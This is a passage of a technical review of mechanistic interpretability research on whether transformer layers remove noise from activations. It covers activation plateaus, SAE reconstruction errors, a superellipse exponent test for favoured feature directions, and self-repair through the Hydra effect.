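The last step also needs the original noisy vector, separate from the layers' updates. A standard residual stream keeps that vector only as one term in a running sum, so the network in the theory has a long-range connection that carries it past all the layers. The network also has a single head, the same weights at every layer and no MLPs, and the noise level is known. Smart and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that trained transformers do the same thing.

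### Attention that strengthens the signal

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, model clean data differently. In their model, each token belongs to one of several low-dimensional subspaces, and its noise is the part that lies in the others. They assign each attention head one subspace and use the same matrix for queries, keys and values. They prove that every layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 + ητ, where η is the step size and τ is a threshold between ½ and 1. With ητ = 0.25, twelve layers would increase the ratio almost 15-fold.

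The proof relies on a softmax followed by the threshold τ. In the head for a token's own subspace, the token is far more similar to itself than to any other token, so nearly all its weight goes to itself. In the other heads, no weight exceeds τ, so they write nothing. Each layer therefore amplifies the signal and leaves the noise unchanged, which dilutes the noise with hardly any retrieval from other tokens. The proof also assumes that all the subspaces are orthogonal, so their combined dimension can't exceed the stream's, which rules out superposition.

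Wang and colleagues trained language models built this way, with a plain softmax and no MLPs. A version with ordinary attention matrices and 122 million parameters predicted the last word of passages in LAMBADA, a standard test, with 38% accuracy, compared with 40% for a GPT-2 model of 124 million. The version that follows the denoising derivation more closely, by sharing one matrix per head, did worse, reaching 25% with 102 million parameters and 29% with 182 million. The researchers measured the signal-to-noise ratio on synthetic data, not inside the language models.

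### From these models to a language model

The patterns an attention head compares are other tokens in the context, so a feature active at only one position has no second copy to retrieve. Averaging can reduce noise in features that many tokens share. If a head averages 16 tokens that each have a feature at strength 1, with independent noise of 0.11, the feature stays at 1 and the noise falls to about 0.03. But a feature that only one of the 16 tokens has falls to 1/16 of its strength.

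The head then applies its value matrix, so its output may be a different feature, such as a country's name retrieved from the position of its capital. The layer adds this output to the stream, whereas a Hopfield update replaces the old state. In the two-pattern example at β = 5, adding the first update to the state (0.8, 0.4) gives (1.68, 0.52). The unwanted coordinate grows from 0.4 to 0.52, but its ratio to the other coordinate falls from 0.50 to 0.31.

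Each layer takes only one step, but this is less of an objection because one step worked best with clean examples. But the Hopfield convergence theorems have little bearing on an ordinary transformer, because it takes one step and then moves to a layer with different weights. They apply more directly to models that repeat the same layers.

A fixed dictionary of features would have to be stored in the weights, so the MLP is a more natural place for it. A common interpretation treats an MLP as a key-value memory. Each neuron's input weights are a key that is compared with the stream, and its output weights are the value written when they match. Ramsauer and colleagues propose a similar layer, with learned patterns in place of context tokens, as a substitute for a fully connected layer. Their layer uses a softmax, so giving one pattern more weight leaves less for the others. An ordinary MLP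 applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which suits a sum of features better because, for example, two features at 1 and 0.8 would both pass a threshold of 0.5.

A layer has far fewer neurons than features, so an MLP that worked as a cleanup memory would need neurons that each serve many features, as in the designed correction layer.

The attention-only models are some evidence that MLPs do not do all of the cleaning. If cleaning depended on MLPs, removing them should have lowered the LAMBADA score by more than two points, unless attention can do the cleaning instead or models of that size need little of it.

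## Disturbing activations and measuring whether the effect fades

Researchers can test whether a trained language model removes noise from its activations by pushing an activation away from its normal value, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much of the disturbance is left. They don't need to know which component would remove the noise.

### The basic experiment

An experimenter runs the model on an ordinary prompt and saves its activations. In a second run on the same prompt, the experimenter replaces one vector in the residual stream with an altered copy, runs the later layers, and compares the two runs.

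Experimenters usually disturb an early layer and measure the effect at a late one, so that as many layers as possible can respond. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturb layer 2 and measure at the second-to-last layer, because the last one behaves atypically. Like most experimenters, they usually alter only the last token's vector, from which the model predicts the next word. Attention can then still bring in clean information from the earlier tokens, which is impossible when every token is altered.

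The simplest option is to push the activation in a random direction. But real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a random push mostly leads to regions where real activations rarely lie. A fairer comparison uses covariance-matched directions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Adding a vector also changes the stream's length, and normalisation then rescales everything else in the stream. Many experimenters therefore rotate the activation and keep its length constant, which is called a norm-matched perturbation. To turn an activation a by an angle α toward a direction d, they compute

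a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

where ‖a‖ is the length of a and d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. A rotation of 10 degrees moves the activation by 17% of its length, and one of 40 degrees moves it by 68%.

The distance between the two runs' activations at a late layer measures internal changes that may not show up in the prediction. To see whether the prediction changed, experimenters use the KL divergence between the two runs' output probability distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

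Nonaka (2026), in the thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, formalizes this using a chosen tolerance r. The activation plateau around an activation a is the connected region containing a in which the output stays within r of its original value. Every continuous network has such a region around every activation, even before training, so the evidence has to come from the region's size and shape compared with some baseline, not from its existence alone.

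### Plateaus in GPT-2 small

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) compared the effects of disturbing real and artificial activations in GPT-2 small. They took 10-token passages of web text and rotated the last token's vector as it entered the second layer. When they started from a real activation, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but when they started from an artificial activation with the same mean and covariance as real ones, it rose almost at once.

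They also found that a real activation was more sensitive to pushes toward another real activation than to pushes toward an artificial one. This fits the theory of error correction. Two real activations should differ in at most a few hundred features, so a push from one toward the other changes each of those features a lot and soon crosses a correction threshold. A push toward a random point spreads the same change over many more features.

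*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 1,000 pushes of each kind. On average, the output changed fastest at a push length of 20.6 toward real activations and 26.2 toward artificial ones. A typical activation in that layer has a length of 56.

The difference in sensitivity now looks doubtful, because both experiments defined the direction toward another activation as that activation minus the current one. Each step therefore also subtracts some of the current activation, including the features the model is using. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two other activations, testing it on about 2 million tokens at layer 6. The output changed less than before, and real directions had nearly the same effect as covariance-matched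 ones. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result. Rotating at constant length does not fully avoid the problem, because real activations share a component, and turning one toward another keeps that component while shrinking what is specific to the first.

The plateaus do not depend on this comparison, because Heimersheim and Mendel pushed real and artificial starting points in the same kind of direction. Giglemiani and colleagues tried to build better artificial starting points from the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their most careful version copied the strengths of a real activation's active directions and their angles to the strongest one. It also used a strongest direction that is active about as often in general as the original. Real activations still had flatter plateaus. Adding together a suitable number of SAE directions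 is therefore not enough to produce what the model treats as normal.

Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that their plateau result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely when its activations are unusual.

### Stable regions in larger models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved in a straight line from one to the other. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very". Along most of the line, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed near one of its two end values, and it jumped sharply between them. For two sentences that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly along the line. Janiak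 and colleagues infer that the first two activations lie in different stable regions and the other two lie in the same region.

They then measured 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. In untrained models, the median curve was close to a straight line. The jump became steeper with more training and in larger models, and OLMo-1B stopped sharpening earlier than OLMo-7B. They reported similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations, so the exception may depend on the method or the model version.

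Shinkle and Heimersheim, whose 2025 experiments Nonaka summarises, looked for the layers that produce the plateaus. They moved between pairs of activations in GPT-2 Large and recorded the result after every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump steeper. When they froze the MLP outputs at their average along the path, the plateaus disappeared, but freezing the attention outputs had little effect. The MLPs were also most sensitive to their inputs near the jump.

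Small effects of this kind multiply with depth, so no single layer would need to do much correcting. If each of 30 layers stretched differences by 10% near the boundary and shrank them by 5% elsewhere, the whole network would stretch them 17-fold near the boundary and shrink them to about a fifth of their size elsewhere.

In the newest replication, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations through a full circle in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed as the input turned. The output changed slowly near a real activation and fastest at about 90 degrees on either side. It also changed slowly near artificial activations with realistic statistics, whereas in the GPT-2 small experiment the output changed almost as soon as artificial activations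 were disturbed. The experiments also differed in method, since Finlayson and colleagues measured across a few layers and often removed the context.

A clearer difference appeared on circles that passed through two activations. Between two real activations, the output changed faster and then slowed again, as if a barrier separated them. Two artificial activations usually shared one region where the output changed slowly. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

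Finlayson and colleagues also tracked the length of the vectors. Real activations generally grow from layer to layer, but artificial ones shrank at many layers. A layer can shorten the residual stream only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. Over later layers, the artificial activations began to grow at rates closer to those of real ones. The layers therefore seem to remove something that does not belong, although an artificial activation has no correct original to recover.

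A push that crosses a barrier can leave the activation in the wrong region. The researchers used this to make Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese. For each token, they chose the push strength that would move the activation to the slowest point of the neighbouring region. On web text, the most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% when they used the best single strength for all tokens.

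### Errors left by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of disturbance because they never reconstruct an activation exactly. In March 2024 Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random errors of the same size. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when Gurnee altered the activation at only one token, so errors accumulating across the text do not fully explain it.

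Part of this apparent defect in the autoencoders came from using random errors as the baseline. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random error's component along any given direction is typically only 1/√768, or about 4%, of the error's length. Much of the error also falls along directions in which real activations hardly vary. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used errors matched to the covariance of real activations, the effect was generally closer to that of the reconstruction. The two effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but a gap remained at some other layers.

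The reconstruction errors are also far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. If an autoencoder has no direction for some feature, its reconstruction leaves that feature out, and the error points along it. A layer that removes random interference but preserves features would pass such an error on in full. A network with error correction would therefore show large effects from SAE errors, but so would a network without it whose later layers depend on the missing features.

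### Injected vectors that seem to fade

The experiments so far compare outputs at the end of a run or across a block of layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) instead followed one disturbance through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" from the average difference between sentences with and without the concept, then added them to the stream. At each later layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the disturbed and clean streams (1 when both point the same way), the ratio of their lengths, and the projection of their difference onto the injected vector.

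The cosine returned toward 1 over the following layers, and the projection decayed. Hahami and colleagues describe the decay as exponential, without giving a rate, and conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

The disturbance still left information that the model could use. When the researchers injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, versus 10% for guessing. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the affected sentence. A disturbance can therefore fade at the tokens where it was injected, after attention has already copied its effects to other tokens.

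The model could not locate vectors injected at late layers. Hahami and colleagues attribute this partly to the fading and partly to the small number of layers left to process the signal. But the residual stream usually has a larger norm at late layers, so a vector of fixed norm is smaller relative to it even before any fading.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes a similar return after much larger moves. The experiments projected the stream onto the directions in which it varies most, then moved it to distant points in that space. The stream tended to drift back toward the average path through the layers, most reliably after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23. But the average path combines many prompts, so a stream that returned to it exactly would lose what distinguishes its prompt from the others.

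### The norm-growth trap

Cosine similarity can rise even if no layer touches the disturbance. Suppose the stream has length 1 and an experimenter adds a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The cosine between the clean and disturbed streams is

1/√(1 + 0.5²) = 0.89

Now suppose later layers write the same content in both runs and the clean stream grows to length 4, still at right angles to the added vector. The disturbance is now only an eighth of the stream's length, and the cosine is

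1/√(1 + 0.125²) = 0.99

The ratio of the two lengths also improves, from 1.12 to 1.01. By both measures, the stream appears to have recovered, but the whole disturbance is still there.

The norm of the residual stream normally grows from layer to layer. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that it grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, so it quadruples after about 31 layers. They favour the explanation that normalisation makes it easier for a network to mask an old feature with larger new ones than to cancel it.

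The table shows what different responses would look like after the same fourfold growth.

| What later layers do to the disturbance | Cosine | Projection on the injected direction | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any later layer | 0.894 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave it untouched | 0.992 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Double it | 0.970 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn it to a new direction at right angles | 0.992 | 0 | 0.5 |
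| Remove half of it | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stretch it as much as the stream | 0.894 | 2 | 2 |

The cosine can rise from 0.894 to 0.970 even when the disturbance doubles, because the activation grows faster than the disturbance. The absolute projection reveals the doubling, but it can fall to zero if the disturbance changes direction, so experimenters also need to measure the length of the whole difference between the runs. Diluting the disturbance in a larger activation still helps to protect the output, as it did in the quantization experiments of Chen and colleagues.

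The decaying projection in *Detecting the Disturbance* is measured in absolute units, so growth of the residual stream cannot explain the decay, but a change in the disturbance's direction could. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Except for the vector injected at the last layer, these vectors all caused very similar shifts at the final layer, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), the changes caused by 18 different concepts all turned steadily toward one shared direction between layers 28 and 41. Such changes could seem to fade when measured only along their original directions, even though they still affect the model.

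Other controls provide a baseline for how quickly a disturbance fades. If random and covariance-matched vectors of the same size fade as quickly as a concept vector, the fading is not specific to the concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add a stricter control by averaging the differences between 30 randomly paired activations. The resulting directions keep the covariance of real activations and are constructed exactly like concept directions, except that the pairs share no concept. An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much fading comes from the architecture alone. Its residual stream may grow at a different rate, so that comparison also has to account for the stream's norm.

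### Disturbances that grow

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) estimates the greatest factor by which each block of two small Pythia models can stretch a small disturbance, then reports how much this exceeds the growth of the residual stream. The average over all layers settled early in training, while the values for individual layers kept changing. This measures only the most sensitive direction at each layer, so a network could strongly stretch disturbances in that direction and still have plateaus in nearly all others.

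Extremely small disturbances can behave differently than larger ones. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) compares disturbances of size 0.1 and 10⁻¹⁰. At 0.1, disturbances in some directions grew much more than in others, broadly as a linear approximation of the network predicts. At 10⁻¹⁰, disturbances in all the directions tested, including a random one, grew by similar and very large factors.

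Rounding is one possible explanation. In single-precision arithmetic, neighbouring numbers close to 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding can turn a push of 10⁻¹⁰ into an error a thousand times as large, whatever the direction of the push. The resulting change may still be tiny, since even a millionfold increase would only bring 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴. A plateau only requires the output to stay within a tolerance, so it can occur even when some small differences grow. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the network draws all nearby states together, as an attractor would.

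### Rival explanations of plateaus

Normalisation can produce a curve that looks like a weak plateau. On a straight line between two activations of equal length at right angles, the midpoint has only 71% of their length, and the direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends, so the output of a network that responds only to direction would change fastest in the middle. This effect is probably too small to explain the results of Janiak and colleagues, because their untrained models also normalise the stream but gave nearly straight curves. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found almost the same plateaus in a version of GPT-2 without layer normalisation. But that version was fine-tuned from an ordinary GPT-2, so it may have kept plateaus that formed with normalisation in place.

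A function saturates when it reaches a range where its output hardly changes. The softmax that produces the final probabilities does this when the model is confident. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a push reduces the difference between their logits by 2. If the difference falls from 7 to 5, the KL divergence is only 0.004. If it falls from 1 to −1, the KL divergence is 0.46, more than a hundred times as large. A KL curve may therefore stay flat even when the internal activations change substantially. But plateaus also appear in the distance between late activations, before the softmax. Giglemiani and colleagues preferred that measure because the KL divergence tended to obscure the plateaus.

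Neurons inside the MLPs can saturate too. This explanation is harder to separate from error correction, because Hänni and colleagues' correction layer also uses the flat parts of its functions to remove noise. The distinction depends on whether the flat parts line up with features. Plateaus also don't simply correspond to regions in which every neuron stays on or stays off. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of units in one layer that changed sign between two prompts, although the path between them crossed only one boundary between stable regions.

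Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest that real activations may lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the stream. A network could learn to move slightly displaced activations back to this surface without having fixed feature directions. It would still correct only part of a disturbance, because any movement along the surface, from one valid state to another, would remain. Finlayson and colleagues found that artificial activations gradually began to behave more like real ones, which fits this account as well as it fits feature-specific correction. Comparing pushes along single candidate features with pushes along mixtures of them gives more direct evidence about features.

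## Testing whether correction favours features

If later layers correct errors in features, they should react more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push that mixes two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in June 2026 and found the difference in six language models. The difference is small, about 5% in the size of the push, and it could have causes other than error correction.

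### From random directions to mixtures

The project began with a simpler comparison, between pushes along contrastive directions and pushes along random ones. A contrastive direction points from the average activation for one concept to the average for another, such as from English to Mandarin. *Finding features in transformers* reports that, in three models, pushes along contrastive directions left the activation plateau at much smaller angles than pushes along random directions did. The internal response also tracked the model's behaviour. In the Qwen model, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% after a rotation of about 20 degrees, close to the angle where the change in late activations peaked.

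A strong response along one direction is only weak evidence for error correction. Every network, even a linear one, stretches some directions more than others, and a contrastive direction may be one of them. A mixture of two contrastive directions is a better control because it is made from the same directions being tested. If the network applies a separate threshold to each feature, an even mixture should have less effect than either direction alone, since it puts only 71% of its length along each.

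### Finding the edge of the plateau

The main experiment uses 30 pieces of web text, each five tokens long. For each text, the researchers rotate the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B toward a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median movement over the 30 texts exceeds a threshold.

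A single threshold for all directions did not work because the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive ones crossed it almost at once. The researchers therefore gave each pair its own threshold, a fixed fraction of the largest response along the weaker of its two directions.

For each pair, they make the directions orthogonal to the activation and to each other. If u₁ and u₂ are the results, a mixture is

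u(φ) = cos(φ) · u₁ + sin(φ) · u₂

so φ = 0 gives the first direction, 90 degrees the second, and 45 degrees an even mixture. They measure the plateau-breaking angle for many values of φ and summarise the results with a simple model. It assumes that the response depends only on the sum

S = w₁|f₁ · x|^p + w₂|f₂ · x|^p + …

where x is the displacement, fᵢ is the direction of feature i, wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it, and the exponent p is the same for all features. The plateau then always breaks at the same value of S. Let α₁ and α₂ be the breaking angles of the two directions alone, and α that of a mixture. The unknown weights cancel, which leaves

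(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Plotting the two bracketed quantities against each other gives a superellipse. It is a circle at p = 2, bulges outward as p grows, and approaches a square in the limit, where each feature has an independent threshold. The researchers choose the p that best fits the measured points. Because the formula divides by each direction's breaking angle, p measures only how the directions compare with their mixtures, not how sensitive the directions are.

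When the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to go further by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

in the sine of the angle. That is no extra distance at p = 2, about 5% at p = 2.3, 15% at p = 3.4 and 41% in the limit. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, the mixture breaks it at 21 degrees for p = 2.3 and at 29 degrees in the limit. Hänni and colleagues' correction layer would be close to the limit, because its neurons round away every shift below 1/3.

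### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

With p = 2, the sum S equals xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric d × d matrix and d is the number of dimensions. A has at most d orthogonal eigenvectors, however many features contribute to it, so S cannot make a million separate directions stand out in 4,096 dimensions.

The triangle of three features in a plane shows the problem. For a push of length 1 along a feature, the squared projections are 1, 1/4 and 1/4. For a push at right angles to a feature, they are 0, 3/4 and 3/4. Both sets add up to 1.5, as they do for every other direction, so the response can't be used to locate the features. Unequal weights do not solve this, because a push that mixes in some of a very sensitive feature can then have more effect than a push along a weak feature alone.

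An exponent above 2 removes the limit but does not guarantee that features stand out. In the triangle at p = 3, the sum S is 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 at right angles to one, so it is larger in a direction that is not a feature. Overlaps are much smaller in high dimensions, but there are many more of them. Suppose a million equally weighted features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions. For a push of length 1, S is about 80 along a feature and 79 along a random direction if p is 2.3. If p is 3.4, the values are about 2.5 and 1.5, and the feature clearly stands out.

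The same overlaps could distort the measurement. The formula for a pair leaves out all other features because they are nearly orthogonal to both directions. But in the million-feature example, those other features together contribute more than the two under test, and they contribute about equally to every mixture. This reduces the difference between pure directions and mixtures, so a true exponent of 3.4 would be measured as about 2.3.

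### The directions

The researchers made 33 contrastive directions, most of them from about 30 pairs of matched prompts. Of these, 14 are for concepts such as gender, wealth, tense and refusal, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs of directions, the researchers kept the 318 with a cosine below 0.1, because making strongly overlapping directions orthogonal would change what they represent.

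Mixing the directions changes the text in sensible ways. Given the prompt "The other day I met someone who", Gemma wrote about a man too poor to buy food when pushed toward poverty, and about a woman's earrings when pushed toward female. It wrote about a homeless woman when pushed toward both. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that a direction can steer a model in an interpretable way without being one of its features.

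MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours") is a method by Mack and Turner that needs no labelled prompts. It searches for the direction in which a perturbation of fixed size most changes a later layer's activations. The third set of candidates is the 33 most active of about 16,000 entries in a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers also tested three kinds of control direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) directions are those along which activations vary most, here over 10,000 short texts. Random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Random-difference directions, the strictest control, are differences between the activations of randomly paired texts.

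| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

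The contrastive result is the strongest, with an interval well above those of all three controls. The intervals come from resampling directions instead of pairs, which matters because the 318 pairs reuse the same 33 directions. The MELBO interval overlaps every control interval. MELBO selects directions at peaks of sensitivity, so if the response has several peaks, a mixture of two MELBO directions will tend to fall in the dip between two peaks. An exponent above 2 is therefore less surprising for MELBO than for contrastive directions, which were not chosen for their effect on later layers.

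Two differences in method could explain why the SAE result seems to conflict with the earlier post, in which SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. The earlier post measured how soon a single direction breaks the plateau, and the exponent removes this information. An SAE direction can be fairly insensitive and still have more effect than a mixture. The earlier experiments also mainly used the entries most active on each prompt, while the later one used those most active across the whole sample.

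### Checks on the measurement

If p measures closeness to a feature, it should fall as a direction turns away from that feature. The researchers rotated the directions from 40 contrastive pairs in steps toward random directions, repeating this with four sets of random targets. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

They then varied the experiment one choice at a time:

- They added the push to the activation instead of rotating it, and altered other token positions.
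- They pushed at layers 5, 10 and 20, and measured at layers 30 and 35 as well as 40.
- They measured the response by cosine distance and by the KL divergence of the output.
- They halved and doubled the threshold.
- They took the starting texts from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and a collection of code.
- They repeated the test on five other models: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

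Across the checks, the mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 and the median between 2.11 and 2.50, so the result is unlikely to depend on a single layer, metric or model. The checks covered only contrastive directions, however, so there is less evidence for the weaker SAE and MELBO results.

The superellipse fits the data well, with a median error below 2% of the distance to the curve in every condition. But for p = 2.3 the bulge is only about 5% at its widest, so an error near 2% would be a sizeable part of it. The exponent of any single pair is therefore weak evidence, and the test relies on the difference between groups.

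### A network with known features

The researchers also ran the test on a network whose true features are known. They used Vaintrob's denoising design with 1,024 neurons and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. They set the network's weights at random to −1, 0 or 1 and tuned two scale factors, rather than training it. They then started from an input with two active features and pushed it along 80 pairs of inactive features.

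The exponents were between 3 and 3.4, and were highest when the most features shared each neuron. They fell toward 2 as the directions turned away from the true features, and had already dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 at a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that their value of 2.3 for language models is probably a lower bound, because contrastive directions only approximate the true features. That is plausible, but nobody knows how closely they do so. Well-aligned directions would give the same value in a model that favours features only slightly. The researchers put little weight on the toy network's exact exponents, because the network has two layers, features that are either on or off, and an unusual activation function.

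The toy network also shows that the response formula describes mixtures of two features much better than mixtures of thousands. With 8,192 features, a push along a single feature broke the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3, an even mixture of two at 4.70, and a random direction at 5.93. An exponent of 2.91 fits the two-feature mixture, but if the formula applied to all 8,192 features at once with equal weights, a random push would have to reach about 15 to break the plateau. The million-feature calculation is therefore only a rough guide. This limit also matters for the theory, because real interference is spread over many features.

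There is also no comparison network that is robust without correcting features. The toy results therefore show that the exponent rises above 2 when a network denoises its features, but not that it stays at 2 when a network resists disturbances in some other way. A network that learned its code in training, such as the one in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, would be a useful next case.

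### Other routes to an exponent above 2

Even a network with a purely quadratic response can give an exponent above 2 for a single pair. If the two pushes have partly opposite effects on the late layer, these effects cancel slightly in a mixture, so the mixture has to go further. A cosine of −0.09 between the two effects is enough to produce the 5% delay expected at p = 2.3.

Other pairs will have effects that reinforce each other, but the two cases do not offset each other in the mean. When estimated from the even mixture alone, cosines of −0.2 and +0.2 give exponents of about 2.95 and 1.58, which average 2.27. The median is less affected by this asymmetry, and for contrastive directions it is still 2.30, so cancellation could explain the result only if these directions tend to oppose each other. Reversing one direction in each pair would help to test this, because it would turn cancellation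 into reinforcement, whereas separate thresholds for the two features would delay the mixture's effect either way.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider whether plateaus might come from some general robustness that models learn in training, perhaps because activations sit in wide basins. They reply that candidate directions differ from controls whatever causes the plateaus, and that this difference shows the network treats the candidates specially. This reply supports the measurement but weakens its link to theory. Hänni and colleagues argue that computation in superposition requires error correction, but it does not follow that every network with favoured directions computes in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that they cannot show such computation directly.

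The other alternative is that the network moves stray activations back to the data manifold, which could produce the same ordering. A push from "he" toward "she" leads to a region full of real activations, but a push halfway toward "she" and halfway toward Haskell code probably doesn't, so the network might suppress the mixed push more. Random-difference directions lead to no particular region, which would explain why they show no such preference. The researchers agree that this account broadly fits their observations.

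Comparing different kinds of mixture might distinguish the two accounts. Poverty and female gender often occur together in real text, while two programming languages rarely occur in the same short passage. If the network corrects each feature separately, both mixtures should need about the same extra push. If it instead returns activations to the data manifold, the more common mixture should need less.

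### Using the exponent to find features

If features have high exponents, searching for directions with high exponents might find features without any labelled data. Heimersheim and Mendel had similarly suggested in 2024 that SAE directions could be found or improved by looking for local peaks of sensitivity. Early attempts to maximise p have failed because they found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim now think an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

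This failure is less damaging to the contrastive result than it may seem. A search over all directions will find any that score highly because of a flaw in the measure, whereas the researchers chose the contrastive directions for their meaning before measuring p. However, a high exponent alone cannot show that a new candidate direction is a feature.

A low exponent is also hard to interpret, as a later test of Anthropic's J-lens shows. The J-lens translates an activation into tokens. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, it multiplies the activation by a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, then applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix. Each token therefore has its own direction in activation space. Ferreira da Silva tested 100 pairs of these directions at layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. All 200 tokens were Chinese words, because only one pair of English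 tokens had a cosine below 0.1.

The J-lens directions did not look like features, but contrastive directions in the same model did, so the choice of layer or model cannot explain the negative result. Either the J-lens finds directions that are useful for reading the model but that the model's error correction does not favour, or the test misses some real features. Since the J-lens seems to work well otherwise, Ferreira da Silva now trusts both the J-lens and the test less than before.

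## Finding which layers compensate for and correct one another

The exponent p describes the combined response of all the later layers, but not which of them are responsible for it. To find out, researchers remove one layer, attention head or neuron and track how the output of each later part changes. Removing an important component often does less harm than expected, because later parts partly compensate for the missing component.

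### Direct and total effects

A component can raise a token's logit directly, by writing along that token's direction in the final output matrix, or indirectly, by writing something that later components use. Its direct effect is only the contribution along that direction, with the final normalisation held at its original scale. Its total effect is the change in the logit from removing the component and letting all later layers respond.

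Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. "Removing" usually means resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text.

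### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers one at a time from a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also removes information that later layers use.

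In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many late MLPs lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was removed. When the removed layer was a middle one, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grew with the depth of the removed layer, and they accounted for almost all of it when attention layer 23 was removed.

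Earlier researchers had suspected that layers compensate for one another because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to develop backups. But layers also compensate for one another in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

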